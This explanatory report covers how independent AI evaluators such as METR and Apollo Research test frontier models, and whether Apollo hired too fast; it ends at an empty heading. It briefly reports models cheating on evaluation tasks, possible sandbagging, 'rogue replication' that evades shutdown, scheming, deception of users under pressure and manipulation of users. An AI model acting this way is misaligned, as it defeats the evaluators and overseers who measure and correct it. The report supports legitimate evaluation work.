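# Scaling up a small independent AI evaluation organisation: rapid hiring and limited access to frontier models

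## What does an independent AI evaluator do, and what does it need?

An independent AI evaluator is an organisation that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models and reports on their abilities, behaviour or risks. It is neither part of nor controlled by the developers that make the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, including ones that a developer uses internally and has not released. The best-known evaluators outside government, METR and Apollo Research, are small and young. Since 2023, they have needed more staff than a small organisation can easily find and manage, and they have been able to study unreleased models only as far as developers let them.

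### Why outside testing is wanted

Developers already test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI rated the three GPT-5.6 models under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding which abilities call for extra safeguards. It rated all three "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below "High" in AI self-improvement. OpenAI set these thresholds itself and judged whether the models it sells had crossed them.

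Outsiders can rarely check such a judgement, because much of the evidence is private. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report with a section on automated research. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. For the review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. A developer's staff can also work with a model before anyone outside knows it exists, so some of the risks begin before release.

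Developers have their own reasons to invite outside evaluators. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors guard against blind spots and self-confirmation, and help others trust the company's own tests.

### One evaluation from invitation to report

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming work, before OpenAI released it. This is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

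The developer first invites the evaluator to do a particular kind of work. OpenAI asks some outside organisations to test a model with their own methods, others to review OpenAI's methods, and subject experts to try a model on problems from their field. All of them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). METR's task was to test the model with its own methods.

METR assessed whether this model, or models OpenAI might build over the following six months, could cause either of two dangers. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down. METR did not assess misuse, persuasion and several other risks, or whether the model's aims matched its makers'.

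Most of the test building was done before the model arrived. METR gives models practical computer tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it, mostly by timing contractors. It used 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety came from HCAST, which has 189 tasks covering cybersecurity, AI research, general reasoning and software engineering. RE-Bench contains harder AI research problems that require experiments and careful use of computing power. SWAA contains short software tasks that can reveal differences even between weak models.

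On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. A day later OpenAI added a version with a visible chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide from ordinary users or summarise. The same day, METR sent OpenAI questions about the model's training and internal uses. OpenAI provided a second checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most critical questions on 10 November. METR learned on 11 November that the second checkpoint was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. The published results date from after that warning, except those METR labels as coming from an early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft two days after the warning.

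METR had black-box access, plus access to the model's chain of thought. It could send inputs and read outputs, but it could not see the model's inner workings. White-box access would have let it inspect or alter the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its internal activity. There are several kinds of access between the two.

METR ran the model in a scaffold, a program that lets it act on a computer over many steps. Each attempt could use up to 32 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This was more than METR had ever allowed, though the gains beyond 5 million were modest. METR then plotted the model's success rate against the time people need for each task and fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "50% time horizon".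 For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, it was 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR spent much of the analysis checking whether that number was wrong. A model can score too high by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR had another model screen 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and staff who read them judged 14 to be real cheating and marked them as failures. If METR had counted those 14 as successes, the horizon would have been about an hour longer. Faulty tasks can also make a score too low, and when METR dropped seven of them, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

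The model might also have failed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR expected the model to be able to recognise when it was being tested (evaluation awareness), which may change how it behaves. Staff and an automated monitor therefore reviewed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered hiding its abilities, though METR called this evidence weak.

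METR projected the trend in OpenAI's models forward on aggressive assumptions and got a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. It used 20 hours as a cautious upper bound. Because that was still below the level it thought either danger would require, it concluded that the risk was low unless progress broke sharply from the trend. The conclusion also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify, for example that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning.

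OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to review and approve the text. At this stage a developer may ask for redactions, meaning the removal of information from an evaluator's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to the review. It published the report on 19 November, fifteen days after the first checkpoint arrived.

The same procedure can fail to produce a usable number. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR treated none of these as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not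 significantly beyond the state of the art.

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists fifteen reports of this general kind that it produced between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with developers. It wrote the other three without any company's involvement. Those three all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and anyone can download the models' weights. Evaluators also review developers' own risk assessments, and since 2026 METR has assessed whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on all four.

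### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective donations, wrote in *ARC Evals* that the project's purpose was to assess whether cutting-edge AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to civilisation. The project tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and published on both in March 2023. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, it announced its separation from the Center on 19 September 2023 and took its present name, as a standalone nonprofit, on 4 December.

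METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps with little supervision. In late 2026 METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. Nearly all of its income comes from donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments from the preceding six months.

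Apollo Research (2023) announced its founding in London on 29 May 2023, with a starting team of eight researchers and engineers. It operated under the legal and charitable status of another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities. It studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but has a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve, and raised money from investors for a separate arm that builds tools to monitor AI agents. One of its three board seats belongs to a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations.

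Apollo has since opened a San Francisco office and, according to *About Apollo*, placed six people within OpenAI for a four-month pilot. They are embedded evaluators, which means members of an outside organisation who work within a developer with close to an employee's access.

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds open-source tools for analysing AI systems. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, founded it with Sarah Schwettmann, and it launched in October 2024, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile of him. In their launch letter, the founders described a plan to let users search for cases in which features related to deception are active inside a model but do not show in its output. Such work needs white-box access, so Transluce's needs differ from those of an organisation that mainly sets tasks and scores the results.

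Other evaluators specialise further. FAR.AI tests, among other things, whether models will manipulate people. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. SecureBio has a widely used test of virology knowledge, and Irregular works on security.

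Government bodies can work on a larger scale. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited over 100 technical staff and has substantial funding, its own computing resources and priority access to top models.

### People, money, access and credibility

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks and required people who could run large numbers of agents, tell cheating from honest success and turn a test score into an argument about risk. Few people have done this work before, and those who can do it can usually also work for a developer. Hiring them takes money. In 2023, Apollo estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year and said it would hire once it had closed the gap. Transluce, in its appeal *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, told donors that their support lets it attract senior technical staff and make longer-term bets. Each new salary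 also shortens an evaluator's runway, the number of months it can operate on the money it has, so hiring ahead of income leaves it less time to raise more.

Computing is the other large cost. At 32 million tokens an attempt, the 385 runs that METR screened for cheating could have used up to 12 billion tokens. METR accepts free tokens from developers but no payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some accept. A developer's cooperation therefore gives an evaluator access to the model and covers part of its costs.

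Developers have good reason to be careful about who gets access to their models, since a leak could expose an unreleased product. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the precautions METR takes to be trustworthy. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees get individual training in which a colleague plays someone trying to get confidential information out of them.

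All this takes staff time, and each new hire adds to the work because METR must train them and control their access. Outsiders are also a threat. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Skilled staff and good access help an evaluator earn credibility, which attracts donors, applicants and further invitations. Access matters because a careful test of the wrong version of a model may reveal little about the version the public receives. In 2024 METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, because it had lacked the access a proper evaluation required and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. METR wrote that whether it expanded such work would depend partly on developers' willingness to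 give access, on what governments required, and on whether it could hire enough people without neglecting its research.

An evaluator also has to convince developers that it will keep their secrets and treat them fairly, while convincing the public that it will publish bad news. METR acknowledged in 2026 that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected how it designed its assessment of the four developers, including how readily it contested their redactions.

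## Did Apollo Research grow too fast?

Apollo Research is the best documented case of a small evaluator deciding how fast to hire. In mid-2023 several donors publicly worried that it would expand too quickly. Its leaders responded, and Apollo later reported on the results. By its own account, it handled its first burst of hiring well. It grew only to the bottom of the range it had forecast, and most of the problems it reported came from over-ambitious projects and too little money. Its later growth is harder to judge because Apollo has published less about it and most of the founding team has left.

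### The argument on Manifund

Apollo Research, then a new organisation, asked for about $600,000 in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, its proposal on Manifund, a website where projects publicly seek charitable funding. It wanted to hire one person to test models' behaviour, one to work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and one to do both. It estimated that each would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including a London salary, benefits, a visa and computing. Apollo then had six technical staff, and a chief operating officer who had previously expanded teams to more than 75 people. It said it had plenty of research ideas but too few people to run the experiments.

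Apollo Research revised its hiring plans within a week of its founding announcement. In the announcement, published on 29 May 2023, it called its starting team "unusually large" and thought it wise to consolidate for a few months before growing further. It estimated that it could use up to $4-6 million in additional funding. On 4 June, after "re-adjusting our hiring trajectory", it raised the estimate to $7-10 million.

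Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave Apollo $100,000 as part of a joint $300,000 grant with another regrantor, Tristan Hume. Hubinger had mentored Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, and declared this as a conflict of interest. He was enthusiastic about the research, especially the plan to combine behavioural tests with interpretability. But he worried that Apollo might be growing too quickly and that generous funding might lead it to hire more people, though he did not know how many it had hired or planned to hire. He also thought a small organisation might struggle to get state-of-the-art models. That would slow its work, and its researchers might then have done more good at a large developer with access to them.

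Other commenters had related doubts. Anton Makiievskyi worried most that growing too fast could do harm, and he saw no way to judge the danger except to defer to people with similar experience. Austin Chen of Manifund, playing devil's advocate, asked whether Apollo could spend so much money productively, since good people are hard to find and harder to manage. He based this on a rule of thumb from technology start-ups and was unsure that it held for research labs. Marcus Abramovitch, who strongly supported the grant, worried that Apollo would spend a lot of time trying to raise as much money as possible.

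Apollo answered that warnings about fast growth were good advice in general, but that in its own case growing too slowly was the bigger risk. It gave six reasons:

1. Its research agenda was clear, and only the number of experiments it could run held it back.
2. The team was already coherent, since many of its members had worked together before.
3. Several members had supervised others, so Apollo had the capacity to manage newcomers.
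4. Talented and motivated people were available, and it was not hard to bring them in.
5. Time was short, and Apollo expected many evaluators to appear that did not care about catastrophic risks.
6. It could always stop. If one hiring round proved too much, it could postpone the next, whereas it could not hire quickly on demand, because most rounds took three months from job advertisement to onboarding.

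Apollo also forecast that it would probably have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it had the funds, and that it could productively spend $5-7 million in its first year and $10-20 million in its second.

### How quickly the staff grew

In its one-year update, Apollo Research (2024) reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time-equivalent staff in about eight months. Fifteen was the low end of its forecast. If those eight months ended when the update came out, at the end of May 2024, the growth began around the end of September 2023. Apollo would then have had its few months of consolidation, whether by choice or because hiring took that long. In its first hiring round, Apollo planned to make two to four offers for evaluations and one to three for interpretability, with start dates between September and November.

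Limited funding probably kept Apollo's headcount down. Apollo told Manifund that it had received about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from smaller donors. Its largest grant was $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy, according to *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). With the $300,000 from Hubinger and Hume, the total was about $2.5 million. Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year for each person, so it could have paid roughly twelve people for a year. Thirty would have cost $6 million. According to Apollo, the AI safety lab Redwood Research started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later.

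Apollo therefore never tried the faster growth it had thought possible. It roughly doubled in size in its first year, but that doesn't show whether it could have managed 30 people or made good use of $7 million.

Apollo Research kept growing after its first year. Its *18-month update* (2024) reported five more full-time hires in six months. After May 2026, its staff page listed 36 people, excluding directors and advisers, and 27 of them were technical staff.

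| Date | Staff | Average growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2023 | 7 (full-time equivalent) | |
| May 2024 | 15 (full-time equivalent) | 1 person a month |
| December 2024 | About 20, if nobody had left | 0.8 people a month |
| After May 2026 | 36 named on the staff page | At most 0.9 people a month |

Apollo added about the same number of people each month, so it grew fastest relative to its size at the beginning. In May 2024, about half the staff had joined within the previous eight months. By December, only about a quarter had joined within the previous six. If hiring ever overwhelmed the existing staff, it was most likely in the first year.

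Apollo reported that it did not grow too fast. Its spending in the last two full quarters stayed within 2% of the budget. New employees were typically ready to contribute to core projects within one or two weeks, which Apollo attributed to procedures it had set up before it grew. This quick start supports Apollo's claim that people in its field are easy to onboard, but it does not show how much of their colleagues' time the new employees took up or how good their work was. The 18-month update adds that the next five hires soon contributed to important papers and to tests of developers' models.

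The estimate of three months for a hiring round was slightly low, at least for later rounds. In its job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), Apollo Research aimed for people to start two to three months after their first interview. Candidates had a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews and a final interview with Hobbhahn. Including the weeks before the first interview, the whole process would usually have taken more than three months, so Apollo was right that it could not hire quickly on demand.

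Apollo Research has never reported using its option to stop. At the end of 2025, it wrote that it was "still expanding and hiring across all teams" (Apollo Research, 2025).

### What went wrong in the first year

Apollo's one-year update also describes several mistakes and difficulties. Some of them would have arisen at any size.

The clearest example is the interpretability project, in which Apollo tried to develop a new framework for understanding models, and a technique to go with it, from scratch in about nine months. The researchers found it hard to check the parts separately, so they took longer than expected to learn whether the whole approach worked. They also moved on to large models before they were certain enough about toy models, very small ones built for testing ideas. The technique, called the Local Interaction Basis, produced mostly negative results, though Apollo still thought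 the theory useful.

In a second project, Apollo set out to build a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait so that they can study it. Apollo wanted to show from start to finish how training a model only on the outcomes it achieves could make it deceptive. This was far more work than expected, and Apollo cut the project down to a small part of the original question.

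Hiring did not cause these problems, since Apollo was already developing its new interpretability agenda when it applied to Manifund. But the problems undermine Apollo's first reason for growing fast, that only the number of experiments it could run held it back. In interpretability, the team needed to find out whether its basic idea was sound. One mistake Apollo later regretted was running more experiments on bigger models before it knew. Extra staff could have helped check the idea, but they could also have made it easier to push ahead too soon.

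The team also lacked outside criticism. For the first six months Apollo kept its interpretability work private because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable models. It later said that the lack of feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, and was unsure whether the decision had been right. It talked informally to experts during its first nine months but had no official advisers, which it later considered a mistake. By April 2024 it had appointed Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo as advisers. Regular advisers might have questioned the size of the two projects earlier. Hiring more staff did not replace outside advice, and the leaders could have appointed advisers when Apollo had seven people.

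Other difficulties came from a lack of money. Apollo's leaders spent much more time on fundraising than they had expected, which left less time for research. Apollo also lost good candidates and some staff to industry, because it could not match the salaries they expected or make firm offers quickly enough. In 2023 it had told Manifund that its salaries were between a half and a tenth of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. It had also said that many talented people in AI safety could not find jobs. That is consistent with its trouble hiring, since Apollo found enough people to double its staff, but not always the people it most wanted.

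Apollo's position had improved by December 2024. Its first-choice candidates had accepted all five of its latest offers, and its applicants were more senior than before. It had narrowed its projects, and it was sharing its work earlier and holding regular calls with its advisers.

Apollo still wanted donors who would commit at least $1 million a year over the long term, and its leaders wrote that raising money had "meaningfully detracted" from their technical work and management, as Abramovitch had feared. This weakens Apollo's claim that it had enough management capacity, since experienced managers can give new staff little help while they are raising money.

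Apollo's growth and its lack of money are hard to separate, because hiring created some of the need for funds. At $200,000 a person, going from 7 to 15 people raises yearly costs from $1.4 million to $3 million. Apollo's policy was to keep at least six months of runway, and in the second half of 2024 it averaged nine. In 2023, however, it had told Manifund that more than ten months would make planning much easier and help it attract experienced people, who are often unwilling to join an organisation that may soon run out of money. With a slower start, it could have built up a longer runway but would have done less research in 2024.

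Nearly all of this evidence comes from Apollo's leaders, in updates that also asked readers for donations. This gave them a reason to blame difficulties on a lack of money, and little reason to say that they had hired more people than they could manage. Their account is more believable because they readily admit errors of judgement, but the updates do not include the views of people who left. Apollo's Manifund donors did not use the project's page to follow up their doubts. Apollo posted a link there to its one-year update, and closed the project more than two years after the grants, "after forgetting about it for a long time".

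There is also no comparable organisation that had the same team and agenda but hired more slowly. Apollo demonstrated its best-known early result, that a language model could deceive its users under pressure, at the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. Its first new recruits were only just due to start then. The larger team of 2024 tested several developers' models, which a team of seven would have found hard to do alongside its research, but it is impossible to say whether ten people would have managed nearly as much as fifteen.

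### The end of the interpretability team

Interpretability was half of Apollo's original research programme, and the plan to combine it with behavioural tests was a large part of Apollo's appeal to Hubinger. In December 2024 Apollo still hoped to expand its interpretability work and was looking for a large funder to support this. It thought most interpretability research followed the same directions as the work inside the big developers, and it wanted to become the organisation that improved and challenged those methods from outside.

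Apollo appears to have wound down its interpretability team. In a job advertisement in autumn 2025, it wrote, "We are not hiring for interpretability roles." Its later staff page has categories for science, governance, monitoring and product, but none for interpretability. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) does not mention interpretability.

The people who had led the work moved on. Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who guided the team, is now a principal investigator at the AI company Goodfire, according to *Lee Sharkey* by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, who ran the team day to day in 2023, no longer appear on Apollo's staff page. Stefan Heimersheim, another Apollo interpretability researcher, went to the evaluator FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's profile *Stefan Heimersheim*.

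Apollo has not explained the change in its published updates. It may not have found the large funder it was looking for. Sharkey, the team's most senior member, also left, which could have been a cause or a result of the change. Demand for tests of scheming was rising, and Apollo's leaders may have decided to concentrate on those tests. Fast hiring is a less likely explanation, since Apollo had wanted more people for interpretability and ended up with fewer. The mistake was more likely the original plan, which required about seven people to pursue two difficult research programmes and also advise governments.

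The field lost less than Apollo did. In late 2024 the team was working on a way to break a model's weights down into simple parts, each responsible for one mechanism. According to Sharkey's list of posts, a first paper on such a method appeared on Apollo's site in January 2025. Sharkey's team at Goodfire has continued this work, but the attempt to combine the two kinds of research within one small evaluator ended.

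### The expansion of 2026

Apollo's first hires in 2023 joined a small group that worked in one city and already had a research plan. Since then Apollo has added offices and new kinds of work. At the end of 2025 it advertised its first job in Washington, DC, and its first full-time legal post. It gained its product arm when it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026.

By May 2026 Apollo had three people in San Francisco and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. It also planned to open a Washington office in June. A new monitoring team was doing research and building a commercial product, Watcher, which controls and records what AI coding agents do. In its main research programme, Apollo now prioritised studying whether and how scheming will arise in future models over evaluating current models.

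Several of Apollo's old arguments for fast growth are weaker in these conditions. In 2023 it could point to a team whose members knew each other well. Of the eight starting members it named then, only Hobbhahn, Chris Akin and Jérémy Scheurer were on the staff page after May 2026. Beren Millidge, one of the other five, had left early and on good terms. The more recent team has been steadier. Nine of the eleven people listed on the evaluations team in the autumn 2025 advertisement were still on the later staff page.

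Management may be under more strain than before. In autumn 2025 Hobbhahn managed all eleven members of the evaluations team, though they led their own projects. He also ran the organisation and held the final interview with candidates for that team. Apollo has since hired many more technical staff, and it has not published figures on how quickly they settled in, how its projects have gone or how its leaders divide their time. It has reported no harm from the expansion. Even so, Hubinger's worry about pace applies more strongly now, when Apollo is adding offices, a product and a new research programme at once, than it did when he was funding it.

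### Whether Apollo got access to the models

Hubinger's other worry, that Apollo would be unable to get access to state-of-the-art models, did not come true. In its first year, Apollo tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, before OpenAI launched it. In 2024 it tested GPT-4o and later got access to o1 before the public release. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists seven models whose system cards include Apollo's tests: OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. In an entry dated 3 September 2026, Apollo also reports testing a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

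Growth has made some of Apollo Research's work possible, including the OpenAI pilot described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The six people in the pilot were about a sixth of the staff that Apollo had listed earlier in the year, but would have been almost the whole organisation in autumn 2023.

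## What goes wrong inside a small evaluator when it hires quickly?

Apollo Research reported little trouble absorbing its first recruits. The donors who urged caution had in mind a general danger of hiring quickly. New staff need time from existing staff, and in a small organisation the same few people choose, train and supervise recruits, check results and raise money. Economists and software engineers described the effects long before AI evaluators existed, and the AI safety lab Redwood Research experienced some of them between 2021 and 2023.

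### The time of experienced staff

Hiring takes up senior researchers' time before anyone new starts work, because few other people can judge whether a candidate can do the job. Suppose an evaluator gives serious candidates three technical interviews, as Apollo does, and ten candidates reach this stage per hire. If each interview takes a senior researcher an hour and a half, including preparation and notes, one hire takes 45 hours of interviewing and five take 225 hours, which is more than five working weeks.

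Recruits then have to learn how the evaluator runs its tests and what counts as cheating, and they need a manager. A manager who spends an hour a week meeting each person and another hour reading their work needs 10 hours a week for five people and 22 for eleven. Apollo's chief executive managed eleven people in autumn 2025. If the team keeps growing, the manager must either give each person less attention or give up other work.

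The economist Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that the need for managers who have worked together limits how fast any firm can grow. The management scholar Mahoney (2009) sets out her argument in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*. Managers who know a firm and one another can do things for it that capable outsiders can't. The firm can't buy this experience, because people gain it only by working together. It therefore depends on its existing managers to bring in new ones, which takes some of their time. If the firm adds people faster than they can gain experience of one another, it becomes less efficient.

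Penrose's limit applies to the rate of growth, not size. Once newcomers have learned the work, the people who taught them have time again, and the newcomers can help train the next group. An evaluator might therefore reach 30 people safely by pausing between hiring rounds, even if it could not do so in one step. Her argument partly supports Apollo's claim in 2023 that its team could grow quickly because many members had already worked together, although its recruits would still have lacked that shared experience. Some recruits do know how an organisation works because they have been its contractors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that METR gave full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors.

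Two large studies have tested Penrose's prediction. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011) used data on 11,525 Swedish firms, and *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. In both, firms that had grown by hiring tended to grow more slowly afterwards. The Dutch data also suggest that a firm can't easily avoid this problem by buying another firm for its ready-made team, because acquisitions slowed later hiring at first and helped it only after two to four years.

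These studies do not show how much hiring an evaluator can handle. Growth may also slow because firms have used up their easiest opportunities, which Lockett and colleagues thought was part of the explanation. Both teams measured later employment growth, but a firm can keep growing while its work gets worse. The Dutch sample left out surviving firms that had fewer than 20 employees in the final year, and Apollo only reached about that size at the end of 2024.

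### Coordination and delay

Brooks explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding people to a software project may not speed it up. A project's cost rises with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress doesn't, because newcomers need training and everyone has to coordinate. The work of training grows in proportion to the number of people, but the work of coordination can grow much faster. If each of *n* people has to coordinate with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. When Apollo roughly doubled its staff from seven to 15, the number of possible pairs rose fivefold, from 21 to 105. The 36 people it listed in 2026 form 630 pairs.

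In practice, few people need to deal with everyone. If 15 people work in three teams of five, each team has 10 pairs and the three team leaders form three more, for a total of 33 pairs. But the organisation then needs three people who can lead a team, and members of each team know less about what the others are doing.

Brooks wrote, admitting that he was "oversimplifying outrageously", that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In his example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only the other two make progress. At least seven person-months then remain for five people with one month left. They also lose some work by dividing the job up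 again, and need more time for testing. The project finishes about as late as if nobody had joined.

Pre-deployment evaluations have similarly tight deadlines. METR had about two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Apollo's recruits could need that long to become useful, so someone who joined METR on the day the model arrived would probably have been little help. Extra people help most with work they can do separately, such as reading transcripts for signs of cheating. They help less with deciding what a score implies about risk, because someone has to consider all the evidence together. An evaluator therefore has to hire people well before it needs them, and often before it knows which models developers will invite it to test.

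V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that a large project can sustain growth of 30% a year, according to the notes to Brooks's book in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*. He thought that faster growth strained the informal ties through which people communicate. For a ten-person evaluator, 30% would be three hires a year. Apollo more than doubled in eight months and reported no such strain, so the estimate is at best a loose guide for small teams. F. J. Corbató of MIT added that a long project should expect to lose 20% of its people each year. At that rate, a 15-person evaluator would have to train three new people a year to stay the same size.

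### Redwood's plan to double every six months

Redwood Research had more trouble with growth than Apollo reported having. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, two of its leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, recalled that it had six or seven staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months. It doubled by January 2022 and nearly doubled again in the next six months, reaching about 20 people, though many were interns or worked part-time. By the time it wrote its first paper on AI control (preventing harm from a model even if the model is working against its users) in 2023, it had shrunk to four full-time staff. It had grown to 12 by the time of the podcast.

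Some of the people who left had been temporary staff. Others left as Redwood lost faith in interpretability, or because a project on adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to make a model fail, was going badly. A later project struggled to use many people well, perhaps because its ideas were still confused. According to Greenblatt, its staff were not very productive, so they were less keen to stay and Redwood was less keen to keep them. In 2023 the leaders were also considering closing Redwood and joining AI companies, so they could not offer anyone a secure job.

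Shlegeris now considers the growth plan foolish, and thinks an organisation should work out what it wants to do before it hires many people. Apollo's interpretability project had a similar weakness. But Shlegeris also believes a larger staff would have worked much better if Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, two experienced researchers Redwood tried to recruit, had joined. Greenblatt was less sure that Perez would have made the difference at that stage of his career. If Shlegeris is right, Redwood's problem was too few senior people for its size, which is close to Penrose's view.

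Two of Redwood's papers give a rough comparison of two ways to staff a project. The first control paper took about four months, with an average of two or three people working on it. Its follow-up, *Ctrl-Z*, studied AI agents and took 16 or 17 months, during which people kept joining and leaving. Greenblatt thinks projects often go faster when a few people take responsibility for everything, because they spend less time waiting for others. However, the second project was also technically harder, many of its staff were less experienced, and at times only one person worked on it full-time. Shlegeris pointed out that the first team had also gained from working in parallel.

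### Start-ups that expand early

Lee and Kim (2024) studied how the timing of expansion relates to success among technology and other start-ups in *When do startups scale?*. Companies rarely announce when they begin to expand, so Lee and Kim used the date each one first advertised for a manager or a salesperson. They had 6.3 million job advertisements from more than 38,000 companies founded in the United States after 2010, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup*.

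Companies that expanded within six to 12 months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. If 10% of the slower companies failed over some period, for example, 12% to 14% of those that expanded early would. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early expansion made a company more likely to be sold or to list its shares. On average, start-ups began to expand after four years.

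Lee and Kim describe a trade-off between waiting, which risks imitation by competitors, and expanding early, which risks committing money and staff to an idea that does not work. Companies that expanded early were less likely to run A/B tests, which compare how different versions of a product perform with different users. This gave them less chance of finding a flaw in the idea before they built an organisation around it.

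The figure of 20% to 40% may not apply to evaluators. The companies chose when to expand, so overconfident founders may have been more likely both to hire early and to fail. The measure also fits research nonprofits badly, because an evaluator that hires three researchers has not advertised for a manager or a salesperson, and its recruits may be doing the sort of testing that Lee and Kim recommend. A nonprofit's survival also does not show that its work is good, since a donor may keep funding poor research or stop funding good research.

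Redwood's experience suggests that evaluators also risk committing too early. The risk of imitation is harder to judge. Apollo wanted to grow quickly partly because it expected competitors that did not care about catastrophic risks. Lee and Kim found that start-ups in new markets tended to expand later than those in established ones, and Lee doubted that many businesses could succeed only by taking over a market first. Expecting dangerous models soon is a better reason to hurry, because a sound method may be of little use if it is ready only after their release.

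### Weaker review and costly mistakes

As an organisation grows, it produces more results, but the number of people who can check them rises more slowly. Suppose three senior researchers can each check one result closely every month, or 36 a year in total. Nine researchers who each finish one result a quarter will keep them fully occupied. If the evaluator hires five more, the team will produce 56 results a year, and 20 of them must wait or go out after a lighter check until some of the new hires can review too. Interviewing and training also take up the senior researchers' time, so they may check fewer than 36.

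Poor review could change an evaluator's findings substantially. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, staff judgements about cheating lowered the model's estimated time horizon by about an hour. A new hire could easily misjudge such cases, and an overworked colleague might not notice the mistake.

A hiring mistake also does more damage in a small team, since one person is 14% of a staff of seven. If an evaluator pays $200,000 a year for each employee and that person leaves after six months, it has spent $100,000 and needs another three months to fill the post. It has also lost the time that colleagues spent on training. However, an evaluator that turns down every uncertain candidate may leave its existing staff overworked.

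### How hiring shortens the runway

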